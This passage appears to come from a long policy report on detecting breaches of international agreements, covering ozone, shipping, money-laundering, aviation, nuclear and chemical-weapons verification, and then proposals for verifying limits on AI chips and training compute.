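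China could not explain HFC-23 emissions the way it explained CFC-11. HFC-23 comes from large, licensed plants whose addresses the government knows, and inspectors can measure it at the chimney. The companies to check are the producers of HCFC-22, ten of which set up the reward hotline for CFC-11. A United Nations scheme once gave HCFC-22 producers carbon credits for burning HFC-23, and some made more of the gas in order to burn it. But the global gap does not show which country is responsible, and part of it may come from sources that nobody has identified.

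The parties returned to these problems in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they agreed to give the Multilateral Fund US$695 million for 2027–2029, including $360 million in new money. On HFC-23, they adopted a decision that encourages governments to share emissions estimates based on air measurements and asks the scientific panel for more analysis. Sharing is voluntary, so a government can withhold data that would embarrass it.

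Members could not agree on better licensing and data reporting, or on measures against illegal trade, even as optional tools. Talks will continue next year. The Secretariat currently only invites members to report proven cases of smuggling. One entry in its *Information reported by the Parties on illegal trade* records 2.7 tonnes of HCFC-22 that an exporter tried to hide from Chinese customs on its way to Iraq in 2023.

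The parties also did not approve new monitoring stations. They had asked the scientific panel in 2019 to identify gaps in the network, and in 2024 they approved $400,000 to assess possible sites. In Kigali they acknowledged that the gaps mattered but disagreed over issues including how host countries would operate the stations. China announced in 2019 that it would begin its own monitoring in 2022, but Yang was still calling for a robust national network in 2024. Scientists still could not trace any new surge of CFC-11 to its source across most of Africa and South America and large parts of Asia.

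## Comparisons across treaties: which designs changed what governments did

The Soviet, Japanese and Chinese cases each show how a government behaved under one set of rules, but not whether it would have behaved better under another. To find that out, researchers have to compare different treaties, or two rules that applied to the same people.

### Pooling the studies of 53 treaties

The largest comparison is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, which Steven Hoffman, a specialist in global health law, and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They used a method from medicine, where researchers pool many trials of a drug into one estimate. Hoffman reports in a piece for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases, reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects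 of treaties statistically. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to pool. The epidemiologist Mathieu Poirier, one of Hoffman's colleagues, puts the number of treaties at 53 in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour. To combine them, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (roughly, the typical size of its chance error). If a study finds that a treaty cut pollution by 10 per cent with a standard error of 5, its Z-statistic is 2. A study that finds a cut of 1 per cent with a standard error of 0.5 also has a Z-statistic of 2, although the effect is a tenth of the size. The pooled figures therefore show how strong the evidence was that an effect differed from zero, and are a much weaker guide to how large the effects were.

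*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, found that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. It found no measurable effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was even associated with more child labour, while the GATT trade agreement was associated with less. Poirier and Hoffman's explanation is close to Hathaway's, that repressive governments may sign for the reward because they risk little by signing.

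The team also looked at four design features of treaties outside trade and finance. Treaties with an enforcement mechanism had better results, while complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no detectable difference. The team defined an enforcement mechanism as a specific penalty from a court, committee or other legal authority, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. This seems narrower than the definition in the study's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which counted "naming and shaming" as well as fines. The difference matters for organisations whose main penalty is to put a country on a public list.

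Detection may still be useful despite the finding on transparency. Most of the environmental treaties that Raustiala surveyed relied on governments' reports about themselves. If most of the "transparency" in the pooled studies was of this kind, the studies provide little evidence about surprise inspections or air sampling. The finding on enforcement has a similar weakness, because a treaty can provide for penalties that its members never impose. For example, the Montreal Protocol's members could have suspended China's privileges over CFC-11 but did not.

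Trade treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism, and ABC 17 News reports that only nine of the 20 in the study had one. A likely reason is that trade treaties exchange benefits. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that members of the World Trade Organization trade one concession for another, whereas a government gains nothing comparable when another country respects its own citizens' rights. If one country raises an illegal tariff, exporters elsewhere notice at once and their governments can withhold trade benefits in return, but a government can't sensibly retaliate in kind when another country tortures people.

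The team found the largest effects in studies that measured a treaty's impact from signing, much smaller effects in those that measured from ratification, and none in those that measured from the date the treaty took legal force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that the negotiations, with their publicity and contact between officials, may change behaviour more than the law does. But governments may also sign when they are already changing course, as many IMF members did when they promised to stop restricting payments. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums were also more effective, perhaps because a few like-minded governments can agree on stricter terms.

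Pooling very different treaties also makes it hard to tell a good design from an easy problem. *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Mitchell 2006) gives the example of the Montreal Protocol and CITES, the convention on endangered species. A limited number of plants make ozone-depleting chemicals, while millions of people could smuggle a protected animal, so CITES would be harder to enforce even if the two treaties had identical rules. Negotiators knew this and wrote different rules for each treaty. The problem therefore affects both a treaty's design and its results, and a statistician who adjusts for the problem may still be unable to say what the treaty added. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they expect to keep, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. They may also insist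 on penalties where cheating is most tempting, which would make it look less effective.

### Two rules for the same ships

Twelve years earlier, Mitchell had found a case that avoids much of this difficulty. Governments had adopted two kinds of rules against oil pollution from tankers, and both applied to the same industry in the same countries at the same time.

An empty tanker needs extra weight to sail safely. Until the 1950s, captains pumped seawater into some of the empty cargo tanks and washed out others. The water mixed with oil left in the tanks, and captains pumped the mixture into the sea before they reached the next port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates that tankers lost about 0.4 per cent of their cargo this way, or some 400 tons a voyage for an average tanker. The world's fleet discharged a million tons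 or more a year, about twice as much as accidents spilled.

The International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL) limits these discharges in three ways and also requires tankers to carry equipment that reduces them. *Segregated ballast tanks* hold only seawater, so the ballast never touches oil. *Crude oil washing* cleans the cargo tanks with oil instead of water. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built between 1980 and 1982 needed segregated tanks, and those built after 1982 needed both.

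| Rule | How officials can detect a breach | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| No visible oil within 50 miles of the coast | Air and sea patrols | Courts of the country that detects it |
| No more than 60 litres of oil a mile further out | Air and sea patrols | Courts of the country where the owner registered the ship |
| No more than 1/15,000 of cargo capacity per voyage | Inspectors at oil-exporting ports find the tanks suspiciously clean | Courts of either country |
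| Required equipment | Inspection during construction or in any port | Any country that finds the breach can prosecute, or detain the ship |

Owners had a financial reason to prefer the discharge limits to the equipment rule, which required segregated tanks. These tanks added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage. A careful crew could meet the discharge limits without them and save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage, although that oil often belonged to an oil company rather than the firm that ran the ship. Oil and shipping companies supported the discharge limits, and most shipping countries opposed the equipment rule.

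Tanker owners, however, complied far more with the equipment rule than with the discharge limits. From 1954 to 1978, when the rules covered only discharges, tankers released between three and thirty times the legal limit, according to figures that Downs and colleagues take from Mitchell's research. After the equipment rule came in, almost all owners installed the equipment. These figures cover different periods, so they are not perfectly matched. But MARPOL kept discharge limits alongside the equipment rule, and *Regime design matters* (Mitchell 1994) found far higher compliance with the equipment rule while both were in force.

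Tankers discharge oil at sea, often at night, and the oil on a beach does not show which ship it came from. But any port inspector can see that a tanker lacks a required tank, at any point in the ship's life. Port officials were already boarding tankers to check certificates, so governments could enforce the equipment rule without new patrols. Detecting excessive discharges by looking for clean tanks depended on officials in oil-exporting countries, who had little reason to delay their customers' ships over pollution elsewhere.

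The equipment rule also stopped most violations before a ship sailed. A captain could break a discharge limit on every voyage without anyone's help, but an owner who wanted to leave out the tanks needed a shipyard to build an illegal ship, a classification society (a private body that certifies ships) to approve it, and an insurer to cover it. These firms were few, had reputations to lose, and got no share of the money the owner would save.

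A port could detain a tanker that sailed without the equipment. Each day of detention cost the owner about $20,000 in lost business, well above the usual fine. Leaving out the tanks saved $5 million, so it would have taken 250 days of detention to cancel the saving. But a port could hold a tanker until it no longer threatened the sea, and the next port could do the same, so a tanker without the equipment was hardly worth building.

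Downs and colleagues, who belong to the enforcement school, use the case to argue that transparency worked only because ships could be detained. Mitchell credits both transparency and detention, along with the lower cost to governments and the prevention of violations. His comparison can't separate these causes, since the equipment rule had all of them and the discharge limits had few. But it does show that governments sometimes keep rules they did not want. Shipping countries accepted the equipment rule largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

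Equipment helps only if it removes the temptation to pollute or the crew uses it. Segregated tanks keep ballast water away from oil whatever the captain wants. Ships must also carry a separator to clean the oily water that collects near the engines, but crews can bypass it. Blank Rome's *Oily Water Pollution Prosecutions Continue* reports that in August 2022 the company managing the bulk carrier *Longshore* and the ship's chief engineer pleaded guilty in the United States to keeping false records about oily water that had not gone through the separator. A port inspector could have confirmed that the separator was on board without learning that oily water had bypassed it.

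### Rating the laws and the results separately

Governments can audit how well another country's environment ministry does its job, although they cannot install anything there equivalent to the ballast tank. An *effectiveness review* is an outside audit of whether a government's enforcement works in practice, not only whether it has passed the required laws. The most developed example is in banking.

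The G7 governments created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on the financing of terrorism. Its 40 recommendations are not a treaty and are not legally binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them. Officials from other countries evaluate each country, partly through a visit of about two weeks. They grade its laws and institutions, and separately grade eleven results, including whether prosecutors convict money launderers and whether criminals can hide behind anonymous companies.

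The two sets of grades often differ widely. In April 2022 FATF reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into their laws and institutions, up from 36 per cent in 2012. On company ownership, about half of countries had the necessary laws but only 9 per cent were getting good enough results, so an audit that checked only the laws would have missed much of the failure.

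A country with bad enough grades usually gets a year to improve. If it does not, FATF can put it on a public "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, with an agreed plan for getting off the list. A shorter "black list" includes countries such as North Korea and Iran, and FATF asks its members to take measures against them. In the round of evaluations that began in 2014, poor results could put a country at risk of listing even if its laws were good.

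South Africa's parliament hurried through two laws at the end of 2022 to fix the gaps that evaluators had found, but FATF still put the country on the grey list two months later. Most of the remaining problems concerned enforcement. To get off the list, South Africa had to complete a 22-item plan that included a sustained increase in investigations and prosecutions of complex money laundering. It did not leave the list until October 2025.

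Pakistan, which was on the FATF list from 2018 to 2022, had to prosecute people its security services had long left alone. In February 2020, days before a FATF meeting, a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of financing terrorism. Earlier governments had detained and released him several times. The timing suggests that the list mattered, although Pakistan was also negotiating with the IMF and under pressure from the United States.

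Statistical studies mostly support this. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 IMF working paper that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of a country's national income. An earlier study of bank lending by Olga Balakina and colleagues found little sign of such an effect. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listing made countries more likely to outlaw the financing of terrorism, and she attributed this to banks treating listed countries as a risk. But she measured whether countries passed laws, which is the easiest part of compliance for governments.

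Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested enforcement more directly. Posing as customers, they sent more than 7,400 emails to firms that set up companies for a fee in 182 countries. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in small tax havens, the main targets of FATF's first blacklist in 2000, were stricter on average than firms in the rich countries that had been pressuring them, such as the United States. This is good evidence that pressure on governments can change how the private firms they regulate behave.

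Critics say FATF is too lenient with powerful countries. Its 2016 evaluation gave the United States the lowest grade for preventing the misuse of companies, but the country did well enough on other results to avoid any risk of listing. The test for listing depends mainly on the number of poor results and little on how much dirty money passes through the country. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their real owners, but the US Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not put Russia on either list, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. India's foreign minister has boasted that his government's efforts kept Pakistan on the grey list.

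Listing can also hurt people who have nothing to do with money laundering. Banks may stop serving a poor country because checking its customers costs more than their business is worth, which makes it harder for migrants to send money home. Some governments have used FATF's rules on charities as an excuse to harass their critics. Critics of FATF say other governments produce strategies, committees and prosecution figures to satisfy the evaluators but change little else. FATF has accepted part of this criticism. It rewrote its standard on charities in 2023, and decided to focus its current round of evaluations on richer countries and give the least developed ones more time.

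### Grounding airlines when their government fails

Aviation treaties depend on governments trusting one another's inspectors. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, each country certifies its own airlines, and other countries must accept the certificates as long as they meet minimum standards set through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Careless inspectors in one country therefore put people in other countries at risk.

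In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York. Two years later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to assess foreign regulators. It checks whether a country's government has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for supervising airlines, and puts the country in Category 1 if it does and Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, even if the airline itself is safe. In the early years most of the countries the FAA assessed fell short.

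ICAO began its own compulsory audits in 1999. Its auditors assess eight elements of safety oversight, from basic legislation to how inspectors follow up problems, and calculate the share of requirements a country has implemented. The world average has recently been a little under 70 per cent. As in finance, countries tend to do well on legislation and worse on training inspectors, carrying out surveillance and fixing the problems it finds. If auditors find an immediate danger that the government does not correct, ICAO publishes a warning, which the industry calls a red flag.

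ICAO gave Thailand a red flag in June 2015, after auditors found that it had not properly checked airlines before certifying them. Japan and South Korea had already stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Within months the government had replaced its aviation department with a new regulator, which re-examined each airline that flew abroad. ICAO withdrew the flag in October 2017. The FAA had moved Thailand to Category 2 in December 2015 and did not restore Category 1 until April 2025. The downgrade did Thailand little harm, because Thai Airways had given up its last route to the United States just before it. India, whose airlines wanted to expand in the United States, hired more inspectors and regained Category 1 in 14 months, while Mexico took a little over two years.

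These differences fit the decision model, since a government responds faster when the restriction threatens business it wants. The audits also remove the model's uncertainty about attribution. To punish a government for an illegal factory, others have to show that it was responsible. An auditor only has to show that the government has too few inspectors or that they do not inspect, which is obviously the government's responsibility. In the original example, making attribution certain would lower the penalty needed to deter the government from 75 to 30. Some proposals for international AI rules would certify countries in the same way.

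The system is biased because the FAA grades other countries without being graded by anyone of comparable power. The United States does well in ICAO's audits. Yet American regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX without understanding how a new flight-control system could push its nose down, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Auditors can confirm that a regulator has staff, procedures and legal powers, but they may not notice that it relies too much on the company it regulates. Poor countries also complain that they lose flights because they can't afford to hire inspectors. ICAO offers them technical help, much as the Multilateral Fund helps countries comply with the Montreal Protocol.

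Audits without consequences seem to do much less. Under the World Health Organization's rules, governments grade their own readiness for epidemics each year. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, a 2025 commentary, notes that experts routinely question these grades because governments can manipulate them. Outside evaluators can visit only if the government agrees. Their visits have had limited use so far, and banks and airports don't turn anyone away because of the results.

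### Inspectors after Iraq

An audit gives a government months to prepare, which is acceptable when checking whether the government has enough inspectors. To look for a secret weapons plant, outsiders need to reach a particular building quickly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, could not do this in practice when it most needed to.

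Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and declared its nuclear material to the IAEA. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, counted the declared material and found it all there. Iraq was meanwhile working on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same centre. The inspectors' job was to confirm that declared material had not gone missing, and they had no routine right to enter those buildings.

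The agency discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. Intelligence from a defector helped direct the inspectors. In June 1991 a team near Fallujah photographed a convoy carrying enrichment equipment out of a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. Iraq admitted to enriching uranium about a week later.

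The IAEA already had the right to ask for a "special inspection" of an undeclared place, but it had hardly ever used it. It requested one in North Korea in 1993, after chemical analysis contradicted the country's account of how much plutonium it had made. The agency asked to see two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The request did not get inspectors into the sites, but other governments learned a good deal from the refusal.

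In 1997 the agency's board approved the *Additional Protocol*, an extra agreement that a country can sign with the IAEA. Under it, the country has to declare much more, including uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit declared places, and any building on a nuclear site, at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can wipe surfaces for traces of uranium and plutonium, which are hard to clean away completely. They can also ask to take samples at places the country has not declared. The country can hide commercial or military secrets, as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they came to answer.

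Inspectors use these rights more than a hundred times in a typical year, so a visit does not imply an accusation. The agency asks for access to resolve an inconsistency or to confirm that nothing is there. It can therefore request a visit much more easily than it could demand a special inspection in North Korea.

The best evidence that the protocol can change behaviour comes from South Korea, where it took effect in February 2004. That summer, while preparing the longer declaration, the government told the agency that scientists at a state institute had secretly enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. The government said it had not known about the work. The scientists had enriched about a fifth of a gram, far too little for a weapon, but some of it was close to weapons grade. South Korea might have kept quiet if it had not expected inspectors to take samples at the institute.

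More than 140 countries now have an Additional Protocol in force. In a country without one, the agency can normally confirm only that declared material is where it should be, as it could have done in Iraq in 1990. Brazil and Egypt have long declined to sign, partly because they think the nuclear powers should disarm before asking others to accept more inspections. Inspectors can also lose the protocol's access during a dispute, when it is most valuable. Iran applied the protocol voluntarily from late 2003 but stopped in early 2006, when its case went to the Security Council. It applied the protocol again from 2016 under its nuclear deal and stopped in February 2021, after the United States had left the deal.

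### The inspection nobody has demanded

On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 goes further. Any member can demand a *challenge inspection*, an inspection at short notice, at any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the other member has no right to refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, has to give only 12 hours' notice before its team arrives in the country. The team can watch vehicles leaving the site while it and the host negotiate what it may see, and the host must let it in within 108 hours of its arrival. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only with a three-quarters majority within 12 hours.

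The convention took effect in 1997, and no member has ever demanded such an inspection, although the United States has for years accused Russia and Iran of violating the convention. OPCW officials have held regular exercises to stay ready for one.

A government that demands an inspection takes most of the risk, and much more than it would by making a public accusation. It has to name a place, which may reveal how it got its information. The host then has up to four and a half days to move papers, wash equipment and rehearse explanations, and the Soviet institutes showed how much a host can do with time to prepare. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused government will say they have cleared it. The council can also consider whether the accuser abused its right to demand an inspection and should pay some of the cost. And the accused can demand an inspection in return, as Russia did when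 it sent teams to Pfizer and Evans Medical.

Some governments have also weakened the rule in their own laws. The American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection for national security reasons, although the convention allows no such refusal. If the United States used this power, other countries would copy it. American officials therefore have another reason not to start a round of challenge inspections.

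The threat of a challenge inspection may deter cheating even though nobody has carried one out, but there would also be no inspections if everybody were afraid to use the power. The threat did not deter Syria. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, which the OPCW was thought to have eliminated by 2016. Investigators later proved that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. Other members spent years questioning the gaps in its declaration and suspended its voting rights in 2021, but they did not demand a challenge inspection. Their reasons were specific to the case, since Syria was at war, Russia was protecting the Syrian government, and investigators could study attacks using victims, witnesses and bomb fragments without permission to enter a military base.

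Inspectors gained access after the Syrian government fell in December 2024 and its successors invited them in. OPCW (2026) reported in April that its staff had visited 20 locations in Syria since March 2025, taken 19 samples and collected about 6,000 documents. On 15 January 2026 the new authorities handed over 34 sealed boxes with more than 50,000 pages. At least two of the places inspectors visited in 2025 might be sites that Syria should have declared. As in Russia under Yeltsin, a change of government gave inspectors access that years of complaints had not, and this time the new government also handed over the files.

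Governments do use short-notice inspections when a treaty makes them routine. In the Stockholm Document of 1986, European countries, the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union agreed that any of them could demand to inspect military exercises on another's territory in Europe, and that the other country could not refuse. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk the next summer, and such inspections soon became routine. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave the United States and the Soviet Union each a yearly quota of short-notice inspections, 20 a year at first. The quotas let each government send inspectors without first having to accuse the other side of cheating, and gave it a reason to use its inspections before the year ended.

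## Detecting unenforced limits on AI chips and training

If a government accepted a limit on training runs or on the number of advanced chips in the country, and a domestic company or ministry exceeded it, other governments would want to find out while they could still respond. They would also want to know whether the government had ordered the breach, ignored it or missed it. No treaty yet limits training, so nobody has tried to detect such a breach. The evidence consists of engineering proposals, nearly all from the past two years, and of what happened under older treaties.

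Most of the proposals focus on compute. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, gives two of the reasons. Developers need compute to build the most capable models, and the amount they use for training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Chips and data centres are also physical objects, so outsiders can observe them more easily than data or algorithms.

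### Power and heat

Scientists could trace CFC-11 from islands hundreds of kilometres away because the gas has few possible sources. A training run turns electricity into heat, but so does every factory, hospital and ordinary data centre, and the heat is the same whatever the chips were computing. Power use therefore mainly helps to find very large sites.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated the scale below which this method stops working. Their report was for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. By their figures, 5,000 H100 chips need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. At that rate, 100,000 chips in one place would need 120 megawatts, which would be hard to hide from anyone studying satellite images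 or the electricity grid. But a 6-megawatt building would not stand out, because about 500 data centres around the world already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and over 80 per cent of the electricity that data centres used went to work other than AI.

Computation is also becoming harder to detect from its power use. Each year, chips do about 1.6 times as much computation per watt as the year before, so work that needs 6 megawatts today would need about 3.8 next year and 2.3 the year after.

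### Why follow the chips

Scher and Thiergart would therefore track the chips themselves, starting at the factory, instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Their main argument is that a determined government could probably hide a site with 5,000 chips if it already had the chips. They also argue that chips are closer to what a treaty would regulate. Inspecting every data centre above 5 megawatts would force governments to admit foreigners to buildings that run classified networks, and most of those buildings would contain no AI chips. Finally, fewer than 20 fabrication plants make AI chips, and a handful of companies own them.

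China's environment ministry made a similar choice with CFC-11, stationing teams at the few companies that produced the raw material. Chips should be easier to follow than a chemical, because each one stays in one piece and lasts for years. If a register recorded every chip's owner, investigators could also trace a missing chip to its last recorded owner. Air samples never gave CFC-11 investigators such a lead on who was responsible.

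A register that begins today would still leave out the chips that companies have already sold. These resemble the old CFC-11 in foam and refrigerators, because a violator could draw on them, and investigators would have to estimate how many there were before they could say that a new chip was illegal. Scher and Thiergart wanted governments to start tracking chips early, for example by following the resale of H100s throughout 2025. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has recommended that the US government keep track of sales of American chips, though sales records show only where a chip went first.

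Chip tracking also fails if a government can make advanced chips in secret. A ministry that owned a chip factory could report false production figures, much as the Soviet fisheries ministry reported false catches. Inspectors would have to check the fabrication plants too, which is feasible because there are few plants.

New chips could help by reporting their location. In the simplest design, servers in known places send a chip a message and time its reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow the area. The check needs to reveal only a general location, which governments may find easier to accept than a visit. The replies can be trusted only while a key inside the chip stays secret, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's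 chips would protect it against a well-funded state. Older chips would need a second processor attached, or someone would have to count them in person.

### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors could count the chips at each declared site by hand, which needs no new technology, and install cameras to make sure that none left. Scher and Thiergart stress that this kind of access can often substitute for technical tools that do not exist yet.

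Counting declared chips has the same weakness as the nuclear inspections in Iraq before 1991, because everything declared may be in place while the violation happens elsewhere. Inspectors would also need to compare the count with the number of chips that factories made and sold.

Counting chips also doesn't show how they were used, so inspectors would need usage records, which contain trade secrets and private data. Military sites would be even harder to inspect. Scher and Thiergart advise governments to keep AI data centres out of sensitive bases, so that no army has to choose between protecting its secrets and complying with the treaty.

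Some equipment would limit what chips could do in the first place, as segregated tanks did for tankers. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users does. An operator could therefore group chips in sets of, say, 128, with fast links inside each set and very slow links outside it. The sets could still serve customers but would be inefficient at training a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical monitoring, and nobody would have to see the operator's code.

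### People who know

Employees of an AI company could explain what a data centre was for, as Pasechnik did for the Soviet biological institutes. They would know things that counting chips cannot reveal, such as whether a large computing job was for a customer or to train a new model, and perhaps who had approved it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programmes as the simplest and most ready to use of the methods it covers. (The lead author, Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND, is not the Baker who tested whale meat.) Their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Staff interviews have similar strengths, but their effectiveness depends on how well people can lie.

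The Soviet cases suggest that the number of people who know about a violation could be small, since Biopreparat officially told very few of its staff that their work was offensive. Some Soviet whaling scientists protested, but to the ministry that was running the violation. A whistleblower at a private AI company can at least go to a government that may want to enforce the limit. If a ministry is the violator, the whistleblower needs a safe way to reach foreigners. As AI systems take over more engineering work, a secret training run may also need fewer people.

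### How compute accounting works

Nobody at the Whaling Commission officially asked why the Soviet Union was running more fleets than its quota needed. *Compute accounting* is a way to check for similar excess capacity in AI chips. It compares declared chip use with the chips known to exist, to limit how much use could be hidden. A data centre records what its chips did and for how long, and outsiders check the records. The operator then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

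Imagine a country with 100,000 AI chips that can account for 95 per cent of their time. The missing 5 per cent is equivalent to 5,000 chips. Assume that each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the missing chips could perform

*5,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP*

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for general-purpose models that may pose a systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP. Models above the threshold face extra duties but are not banned. *Beyond the Threshold* defends the figure as a sensible hard limit because operations can be counted. The gap in the accounts is large enough for a training run about one and a half times the EU threshold, or sixteen times the limit of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025).

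The table shows how long different numbers of missing chips would take to reach three thresholds.

| Missing chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 5,000 | 6 days | 58 days | 1.6 years |
| 20,000 | 1.4 days | 14 days | 145 days |

An audit every six months would catch a training run on 5,000 missing chips long before it reached a threshold of 10^26 operations, but even a weekly audit might come too late if the threshold were 10^24. A stricter limit therefore needs much better accounting of chips as well as more political will.

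Percentages can make chip accounts look more complete than they are. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a roadmap for a deal between the United States and China that would track 98.5 per cent of chips, according to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). The remaining 1.5 per cent would be 1,500 chips if the total were 100,000, but 150,000 if it were ten million, and 150,000 chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 19 days.

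The missing 5 per cent could be 5,000 chips that nobody can find, the whole stock running without records for four and a half days, or recorded work with a false description. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides an auditor's job into two checks, both of which must succeed for the audit to work: that the computation the auditor can see matches what the company claims, and that no computation is taking place out of sight.

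### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later.

In the worked example, inspectors must account for all but about 3,200 of the 100,000 chips to keep a secret 90-day training run below 10^25 FLOP. A year later, about 1,070 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time, and a year after that, about 360 could. To keep preventing a secret model of that capability, inspectors would have to raise the share of chips they account for from 96.8 to 99.6 per cent in two years.

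Progress may now be faster than that estimate implies. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, examined how much AI is speeding up research at the company Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. This figure covers overall progress, including the contribution of extra chips. If algorithms alone had sped up as much, they would be improving ninefold a year instead of threefold.

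Treaty members could lower the threshold regularly, as the Montreal Protocol's members tightened their limits on CFCs. They would have to agree each time, and each reduction would bring smaller companies and universities under the rules. Lifland also warns that if a treaty only delays training runs while researchers keep improving their methods, the improvements pile up unused, and capabilities may jump when training resumes or somebody steals the methods.

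A fixed compute limit still has some value, because better algorithms also help those who have the most chips. If governments care mainly about the world's most capable models at any moment, rather than a particular level of danger, they may be able to focus on the largest users of compute.

Dispersed training weakens a different threshold, the size below which a data centre is exempt from inspection. Developers used to need all their chips in one or a few places, but they are now learning to train a model across distant sites. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each do the work of one with 100,000. Even if this cost 30 per cent more, a government set on breaking a treaty could afford it. Inspectors would then have to visit sites with only a few thousand chips. Dispersal affects a count of every chip in the country much less, because the total does not depend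 on where the chips are.

Seferis and Fist are more optimistic in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They studied developers who split or modify their work to stay under a regulatory limit, and concluded that the cloud providers renting out the chips could probably notice. The two views are compatible because Seferis and Fist rely on cloud providers to detect violations, whereas Scher and Thiergart assume that the violator is a state, which could order its cloud providers to keep quiet.

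### Five plans for checking

Baker and colleagues offer the broadest survey, covering rules on the use of thousands of chips for several months. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work alone. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices, one to intercept data passing between chips and the other to measure things such as power use, which shows how hard the chips have been working. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Using several layers is meant to force a violator to defeat all of them at once.

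*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. It reaches this conclusion under deliberately pessimistic assumptions: dispersed training loses almost no efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, armies and spies use AI for secret work, and a treaty might have to cover that work too. Governments would need to install special monitoring hardware in data centres and build a shared data centre, checked by both sides, where they could analyse secret records without revealing them. The report is much less hopeful about verifying limits on AI-enabled weapons, because they move around and no army wants to open them to inspection.

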